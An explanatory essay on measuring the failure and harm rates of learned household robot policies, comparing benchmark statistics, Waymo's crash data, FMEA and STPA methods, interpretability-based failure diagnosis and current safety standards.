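The policies succeeded in 139 rollouts, or 43%. Each cell has so few trials that even 19 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate from 76% to 99%. π0.5's recovery rate of 31% could plausibly be as low as 17% or as high as 50%, so its lead over Wall-X may be due to chance. If the 31% estimate is right, recovery would raise success on the 20-step chore above from 82% to about 87%, because the policy would fail to recover from only 69% of its errors.

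Yu and Qiu sorted the 181 failures into four types. Of these, 171 involved an unstable grasp and 171 involved a loop, in which the arm repeats a movement without making progress. In 130, the policy continued as though a failed step had worked, for example by moving to the box with nothing in the gripper. Only 17 involved poor alignment. The paper describes assigning one main type to each failure, but these counts add up to 489, or 2.7 per failure. A single missed grasp could be counted under three types if the policy doesn't detect the miss, moves the empty gripper to the box and then starts again.

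Zhang and colleagues counted each failure once, under its earliest error. For example, a robot might release a sponge at the wrong time and drop it on the rim of the pot. In a long task, it might lose track after failing to fold a pair of shorts fully in half, because the cloth is then in the wrong place for the next movement. Under Yu and Qiu's method, one such run could appear in several categories, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

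Sampling error is large here too. With 180 failures, the 32% share for missed grasps could be from 25% to 39%, and the order of badly timed releases (18%) and loss of track (15%) could easily be reversed. It is also unclear how Zhang and colleagues selected the 180. They report running 50 trials for each combination of policy, task and setting, which would have produced about 500 failures in the easiest setting alone. The 87% they report for π0's dish-cleaning is also impossible with 50 trials, since each trial changes the rate by two percentage points.

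### A chore left undone and a broken glass

Both benchmarks score whether the robot finished the task. Zhang and colleagues count an attempt that ended in a safety stop as a failure, just like one that ran out of time. Figure's total also combines towels left out of the basket with trials in which a person stepped in for safety. An owner would care much more about the safety interventions, but both kinds of failure lower the success rate equally.

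Most robot papers report only task failures, partly because these are easier to count. A tester can check whether the pen is in the holder at the end, but to count harm, someone must look for everything that should not have happened, such as a spill, a scratch or a knock to a bystander. Laboratory tests also use few breakable objects. The dish in Zhang and colleagues' trials was a paper plate, and Yu and Qiu used pens, blocks and snacks. When an accident seems likely, a supervisor usually stops the arm, so the accident is never recorded. One exception is *HARP-Bench*, which counts how often a robot touches a person.

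Harm is also rarer than failure, so it takes far more trials to measure. Suppose a robot completes 99% of its tasks, and one failure in 100 breaks something. It then causes damage once in 10,000 tasks. A household with 20 tasks a day would see this about once every 16 months, and 1,000 such households would see two cases a day in total. Ruling out a damage rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without damage, or ten months for a laboratory running 100 trials a day.

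### Napkins and homes

The best-known high success rate for a learned policy comes from a test with very little variation. DYNA used its DYNA-1 model to fold napkins with a pair of stationary arms for 24 hours. The company announced a 99.4% success rate at 60% of human throughput, with no human intervention (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the run as an internal test and reports more than 700 napkins folded, while Rivière and Denain report more than 850.

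On the larger figure of 850 napkins, a 99.4% success rate means about five bad napkins, and the 95% interval is roughly 98.6% to 99.8%. But one pair of arms folded all of them at one station on one day, so they form a single cluster, and the run can't show how much the rate would vary from place to place. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA's robots have also folded laundry in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, but they give no success rates for those places.

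Figure's Helix 2.5 folded all four towels and put them in the basket in 62% of trials across unfamiliar homes. Part of the gap between this and DYNA's 99.4% comes from what each company counted, because DYNA scored single napkins and Figure scored sets of four towels. If each towel had the same, independent chance of success, 62% per set would imply about 89% per towel, since 0.89^4 ≈ 0.62. The failure rate per towel would then be 11%, almost 20 times DYNA's 0.6%.

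The two tests used different robots, cloth and scoring, so not all of that difference comes from the homes. The difference is in the expected direction, though, and the 99.4% figure does not predict how well a robot would fold a household's own laundry. A badly folded napkin is also among the least harmful robot failures. DYNA could run its arms unattended for a day partly because nothing at the station needed protecting.

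### The exposure behind a safety claim

Driverless cars show how much experience it takes to support a statistical claim about harm. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same cities, and adjusts for where its cars drive. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the human benchmark. That is about three crashes in total, and there would have been about 58 at the benchmark rate.

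With a count of only three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, but even the top of that range is far below the human rate of 0.21. Waymo could not have shown this with the 7.1 million miles in the comparison its researchers published in 2024. Over that distance, an average human driver would have about 1.5 serious crashes, and would have none about 22% of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo needed at least 14 million miles without a serious crash to support the claim.

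Showing a lower rate of fatal crashes takes even more driving. Humans drive nearly 100 million miles per fatal crash, according to InsideEVs, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it does better. Waymo has driven less than that, so it couldn't show this yet even with no fatal crashes.

An independent analysis from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also favours the cars. It found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported driverless crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo was also the only major robotaxi operator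 they could study, because the others don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Even these figures apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas a home robot first enters rooms that nobody has mapped for it.

### What home services publish

No paid home robot service appears to publish how many tasks its robots have attempted, how many they failed, or what they broke. That includes Tau Robotics, whose San Francisco pilot rents out cleaning humanoids by the hour, and 1X, which offers its Neo humanoid for $500 a month. The closest equivalent is Figure's 30-home test, which the company ran itself without paying customers. Rivière and Denain found limited public data even on Loki Robotics, whose robots have cleaned campuses and offices in eight-hour shifts for more than six months. Loki said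 that many unusual cases required a person to take over remotely.

When operators can take over a robot remotely, a service can calculate its success rate in two ways. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks, finishes 80 alone, and finishes another 15 after an operator takes over. The customer sees a 95% success rate, but the policy's own rate is 80%. A company could honestly publish either number, so it would have to report takeovers and abandoned attempts separately.

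A service could collect the necessary experience quickly. If 1,000 households each took one visit a week, with 20 tasks per visit, the robots would attempt 300,000 tasks in 15 weeks. If they caused no damage, the service could rule out a damage rate above one in 100,000 tasks, though repeated visits to the same homes would widen this bound in the same way. Customers would bear the risk of damage during those weeks.

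It would also need an accurate count of the damage and something to compare it with. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, and its cars' sensors detect minor bumps. A home robot may not register that it has chipped a plate, and the owner may not find the chip until weeks later. Police records provide a comparison for human drivers, although by a US government estimate about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to the police. Household breakages have no similar records. A cleaning company that employs both people and robots could have its human cleaners log breakages for the same chores, which would at least provide a benchmark for the robots' rate.

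## Why failure-mode analysis is hard for an end-to-end policy

Counting breakages takes tens of thousands of tasks, and engineers get the count only after the damage is done, so they also try to work out in advance how a machine could fail. They commonly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each part of a system can fail, the effects of each failure, and how someone would notice it.

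### A table for an engineered robot

Suppose an engineered robot fetches the red mug using four parts. A detector finds the mug in the camera image, a pose estimator works out where the handle is, a planner computes a path, and a joint controller moves the arm along it. The engineer scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D), then multiplies the three scores to get a priority. A high D means the failure is hard to catch in time. The scores below are illustrative, and a real table would have several rows per part.

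| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Means of detection | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Labels the red cereal box as the mug | Owner gets the box | Compare the object's height with a mug's | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| Pose estimator | Places the handle 2 cm too far left | Gripper knocks the mug off the counter | Compare estimates from two cameras | 6 | 5 | 3 | 90 |
| Planner | Leaves the kettle out of its map | Arm tips the kettle and scalds someone | Wrist force sensor registers the contact | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
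| Joint controller | Lags behind the planned path | Mug bumps the shelf | Compare commanded and measured joint angles | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The pose estimator and the planner both score 90, but the pose estimator's failure breaks a mug and the planner's failure with the kettle scalds someone, so a sensible engineer starts with the planner. Checking every path against a fresh depth image might lower the planner's D from 5 to 2 and its score to 36. The engineer then retests the planner and leaves the other three rows alone.

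The table works because each part has a stated function, so the engineer can say what counts as an error. The parts pass each other outputs that a person can read, such as a box around the mug or a handle position. Their faults are roughly separable, since a joint's lag does not depend on the colour of the cereal box, so four parts with three faults each need about 12 rows instead of a row for every combination. Fixing one part mostly leaves the others unchanged.

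### The same table for a learned policy

An end-to-end policy has only one part, so its failure-mode table has only one row. The failure mode is "returns the wrong movement", the effect ranges from a missed grasp to a scald, and nobody can fill in the scores. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the loss of modules that engineers can verify one at a time.

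The policy's only stated function is to match recorded movements. Its design doesn't specify what a mug is or how far to stay from a kettle. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the lack of an advance specification among the problems of verifying AI systems.

An end-to-end policy also has no interface where a tester could check whether it has chosen the wrong target. Probes can find the requested object's name in a policy's internal states even while the arm reaches for something else. The subtask text that π0.5 writes doesn't reliably show which object the arm will reach for either, because the action generator also receives the images and may send the arm to the wrong object even when the text is right.

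That leaves the motor commands, which can't show on their own that a smooth reach is heading for the wrong mug. According to Gupta, OpenVLA's deployment script doesn't even check these commands against any limits before sending them to the motors.

The faults aren't separable either, because a failure can depend on several conditions at once. If a tester lists ten conditions, such as the lighting, the table height and the object beside the target, with five settings each, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen trials can cover all 1,125 pairs of settings. But a failure that needs four particular settings together occurs in only about one random trial in 625, and the tester must have listed all four conditions.

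Retraining an end-to-end policy to fix one failure can change its behavior elsewhere, because the policy uses the same weights for everything. In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried something close to fixing failures one at a time, using a simulated robot that had to put three soda cans in a bin. For each failed attempt, a coding agent wrote a separate program to complete the step at which the robot had failed, and the researchers retrained the policy on the successful repairs. The share of goals it met fell from 63% to 27%, over 40 test attempts. The researchers attribute the drop to independent programs solving similar problems in different ways. When similar failures shared one program, with extra practice from slightly altered starting positions, the share rose to 84%. Retraining can therefore help a great deal, but an engineer has to retest the whole policy to find out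 whether it did.

### How different engineered robots really are

A modern engineered robot probably uses a neural network as its object detector, and nobody can list the images in which that network will mistake a cereal box for a mug. The occurrence score in the detector's row is therefore an estimate from test images. Retraining the detector can change its mistakes on any image, and it can also affect other parts of the robot. If the new detector draws tighter boxes that cut off the mug's handle, the pose estimator gets worse even though nobody changed it.

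Failures are still easier to analyze in a detector than in an end-to-end policy, because testers can check the detector's output without moving the arm. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 labelled images, which a computer can process in minutes. Testing towel folding to the same standard takes 600 robot hours. But the images must resemble the homes the robot will enter, which is as hard to ensure for a detector as for a policy.

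Tables of parts also miss faults that don't belong to any one part. Suppose the detector finds the mug, the planner computes a good path, and then the owner picks the mug up. The arm follows the path into the owner's hand, although every part has worked as specified. *Hazard analysis* often has to deal with such cases. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) attributes many current safety problems to unsafe interactions between components that function correctly. An end-to-end policy that takes new images for every action chunk might avoid this collision.

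Another objection is that learned policies fail in recurring patterns, so engineers can list the patterns without understanding the network. Qi and colleagues' work is the best evidence for this.

### Catalogues of recurring failures

Qi and colleagues built their catalogue by watching a policy fail in simulation:

1. Run the policy 50 times per task on BEHAVIOR-1K, or 200 times on two easier benchmarks.
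2. Have a general AI model, GPT-6 Astra, examine a sample of the failures. It groups together those that stop at the same step in the same way, such as standing at a shut drawer with both hands full.
3. Have the model write a detector program for each group, and run it on every failed attempt.
4. Have it write a recovery program for each group, and keep the program only if it works from at least 70% of the states set aside for testing.
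5. Retrain the policy on successful recoveries, then start again with the new policy.

The first catalogue covered between 82% and 90% of each original policy's failed attempts. After two rounds, success rose from 23% to 34% on BEHAVIOR-1K, from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin, and from 79% to 91% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. One failure on RoboTwin, hovering over a bell without pressing it, fell from 69% of attempts to none.

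However, a catalogue goes out of date when the policy changes. The table shows how often the detectors assigned a failed attempt to the right group.

| Benchmark | Failure modes | Original policy | Retrained policy, same detectors | Retrained policy, revised detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K, 6 tasks | 22 | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin, 50 tasks | 98 | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa, 10 tasks | 48 | 94% | 72% | 94% |

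Failure rates fell for 127 of the 168 modes in the first round. Some of the others became more common because the policy got further into the task. When canning meat, the original policy failed to take the jar out of the cabinet in 51% of attempts. After one round, this fell to 12%, but the share of attempts that stopped at the jar's lid rose from 24% to 40%. After two rounds, most attempts got past the lid, but fetching the sausage became the obstacle and the robot still never finished the task.

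Such a catalogue supplies most of an FMEA row, including the failure mode, a means of detection and an occurrence rate, but not the cause. The detectors also rely on the simulator for exact object positions and facts such as "the drawer is open", which aren't available in a real kitchen.

Missing rare failures is a larger problem. The model examined 20 failures per task on BEHAVIOR-1K. A mode that makes up 1% of failures has less than a 2% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample that size, and a single occurrence doesn't look like a pattern. The catalogue also covers only unfinished tasks, so it would omit a robot that knocked over a vase but still finished.

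### Starting from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts name the losses and the hazardous states that lead to them, draw who or what controls the system, and ask how each command could cause a hazard. They then look for reasons why the command might go wrong and write requirements that would prevent it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the ways a command can be unsafe. It may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early. Most of these apply to the command to open the gripper and let go of a mug:

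| Problem with the command | What happens in the kitchen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The owner pulls on the mug and the gripper holds on | Open when somebody pulls steadily |
| Incorrect | The gripper opens over the floor | Open only above a surface or when a person is holding the mug |
| Mistimed | The gripper opens 10 cm above the table | Open only when the table carries the mug's weight |
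| Out of sequence | The gripper opens while the arm is still moving | Stop the arm first |
| Stopped too early | The handle is still hooked on a finger as the arm withdraws | Withdraw only when the fingers are fully open |

An analyst can fill in this table without knowing how the network chooses actions. A force sensor and a short program can enforce some of the requirements, such as waiting to let go of a mug until the table supports its weight. Others need perception, such as recognising that a person is holding the mug. STPA can also cover hazards that current simulators can't reproduce. An analyst familiar with pets can list "presses on bedding with an animal underneath", but the method won't help someone who doesn't think of this hazard.

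The hard step in analysing a neural network is working out why a command might go wrong. Senczyszyn and colleagues replace this step with experiments. They trained a simulated drone by reinforcement learning to deliver a parcel through a forest, and divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They tested each phase separately under increasing disturbances, including up to half of the sensor's view blocked, delays of up to five frames, and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. They aimed to find the range of conditions in which the drone flies safely, and to retrain it where that range is too narrow.

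A household version of Senczyszyn and colleagues' method could test reaching, carrying and releasing separately. But a forest flight has one goal and a few measurable disturbances, whereas a kitchen robot gets many different requests, and there is no scale for how confusing a counter is. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method gives no formal guarantee for an arbitrary neural policy. It finds conditions under which the policy fails but doesn't explain what inside the network causes the failure.

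### Locating a fault inside the network

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to recover the readable intermediate steps that an end-to-end policy lacks. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the policy's internal states as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A program then matches each feature to a concept from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". A name counts only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active in attempts not used for naming.

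Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If the feature for "about to close" is active and the one for "near the bowl" is not, the policy probably closed the gripper too early, without representing the bowl as within reach. That fault would call for different training data than misjudging the bowl's position would.

To check that the features affect behaviour, the researchers held single features strongly active. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction, so an engineer can't assume that turning up a feature will produce the movement it is named for.

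The features detected failures well in simulation, where an alarm based on them had an AUROC of 0.991 on π0.5. But when a language model used the features to diagnose failures, it was mostly wrong. It named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and in about a third of π0.5's. On a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, it was right in 3 of 8 cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list of concepts, which doesn't cover enough stages of a task. A longer list may help, but for now an engineer who used these diagnoses to fill in the "failure mode" column would usually try to fix the wrong problem.

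### Limits outside the policy, and safety cases

Engineers can use FMEA to analyse a safety filter or a sensor that stops the arm, although neither explains the policy's failures. Such a component has a stated function and readable inputs and outputs, and it stays the same when the company retrains the policy. A row in the analysis might list a depth camera that can't see a clear glass, with a broken glass as the effect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, similarly treats reliability as the result of several mechanisms designed around learned policies, including monitors that detect failures as they develop.

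Fixed limits protect only against dangers that someone anticipated. Robey, quoted by the GRASP Lab, says that shutting down at a preset limit was often enough for older robots because engineers could foresee most of the risks. Engineers won't be able to foresee every danger in a home.

A safety case combines these partial answers into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. For example, a company claiming that its robot won't scald anyone while making tea could argue that the robot's kettle holds only one cup, that a separate heat sensor blocks pouring when a hand is near the mug, and that the policy seldom tries to pour anywhere but into the mug. Retraining the policy invalidates earlier counts of its attempts but not tests of the kettle and sensor, so the company should rely on the kettle and sensor as much as it can.

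Writing the argument down also makes its gaps easier to find. For example, a reviewer can ask whether the heat sensor detects a hand in an oven glove. But a safety case depends on its evidence, and a reviewer who doesn't think of the glove may approve the case without any evidence that the sensor works through one.

### What the standards ask of a learned controller

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a sensor that stops an arm. According to the 2024 ISO/IEC report, mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. A 2021 ISO document on machine learning in machinery excludes safety systems that contain AI and learning systems designed to act beyond specified limits. A household policy that chooses its own movements in unfamiliar rooms could well fall under the second exclusion.

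The ISO/IEC report is advisory. It covers AI inside a protective function and conventional protective functions around equipment that AI controls. The second arrangement suits a robot with a learned policy and a separate stop system. According to the report, a model is incorrect where its training data omit important cases, and reinforcing common cases can steer it away from rare but critical ones. Continual improvement also undermines earlier verification, according to the report, because the model's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

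Process FMEA can also be applied to training, because it examines the steps by which people make a product instead of the product's parts, and training does have separate steps. For example, the recording team might film only one task in each kitchen, and the robot would then take whichever object it usually takes. Counting the tasks per kitchen would detect this problem before training starts. The team could fix it by changing only the recording step, although the change would affect the policy as a whole.

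ISO/IEC is replacing the report with a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series' scope as unchanged. ISO/IEC registered the part containing the requirements in May 2024. Comments on Part 3, which gives examples, closed only in April 2026.

The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots and predates VLAs by years. The second, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition, so the second edition may have come out since.

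The draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions. It requires manufacturers to reduce significant hazards to an acceptable level, and to assess the risk where their protective measures differ from the ones it specifies. How reliable a protective control must be depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how possible it is to avoid. The first two are also among FMEA's three scores. For a control that guards against a learned policy's mistakes, nobody knows how likely a rare failure is. The draft mainly covers human safety, so a robot that meets it could still crush a pet.

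In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes an updated standard for addressing hazard identification and risk assessment without setting limits or proposing test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), a separate draft standard published in January, may fill some of the gap with particular safety requirements for household robots.

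### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of the data-gap view can conclude that a company doesn't need a table of parts, because it can catalogue what goes wrong, collect data aimed at those failures, and retest. Qi and colleagues' results support collecting targeted data. Targeted recoveries raised the soda-can score from 63% to 84%, while about as many hours of ordinary successful recordings raised it only to 64%. The data-gap view would be weaker if failures outside the catalogue persisted through many rounds. On BEHAVIOR-1K, such failures occurred in 14% of attempts at the start, 17% after one round and 12% after two. Two rounds are too few to tell whether more would reduce that rate further.

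If policies fail because they learn shortcuts, the table should list cues in the training data that a policy might follow instead of the right one, such as the kitchen instead of the requested object. Testers would then swap each cue and see whether the arm follows it. The most common failures in Qi and colleagues' catalogue were stalls, such as holding a mousetrap without releasing it. If swapping cues rarely changed these stalls in real homes, shortcuts would explain only a small part of the catalogue.

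Supporters of the engineered-system view conclude that engineers should analyse the sensors, limits and stops, and assume that the policy can output any movement at any time. If a policy with no outside limits completed about 30,000 varied household tasks without damage, that would rule out a damage rate above one in 10,000 and could show that this assumption is too cautious. The company would have to repeat the trials after each retraining, unless it could show from the network's internals which behaviours had changed.
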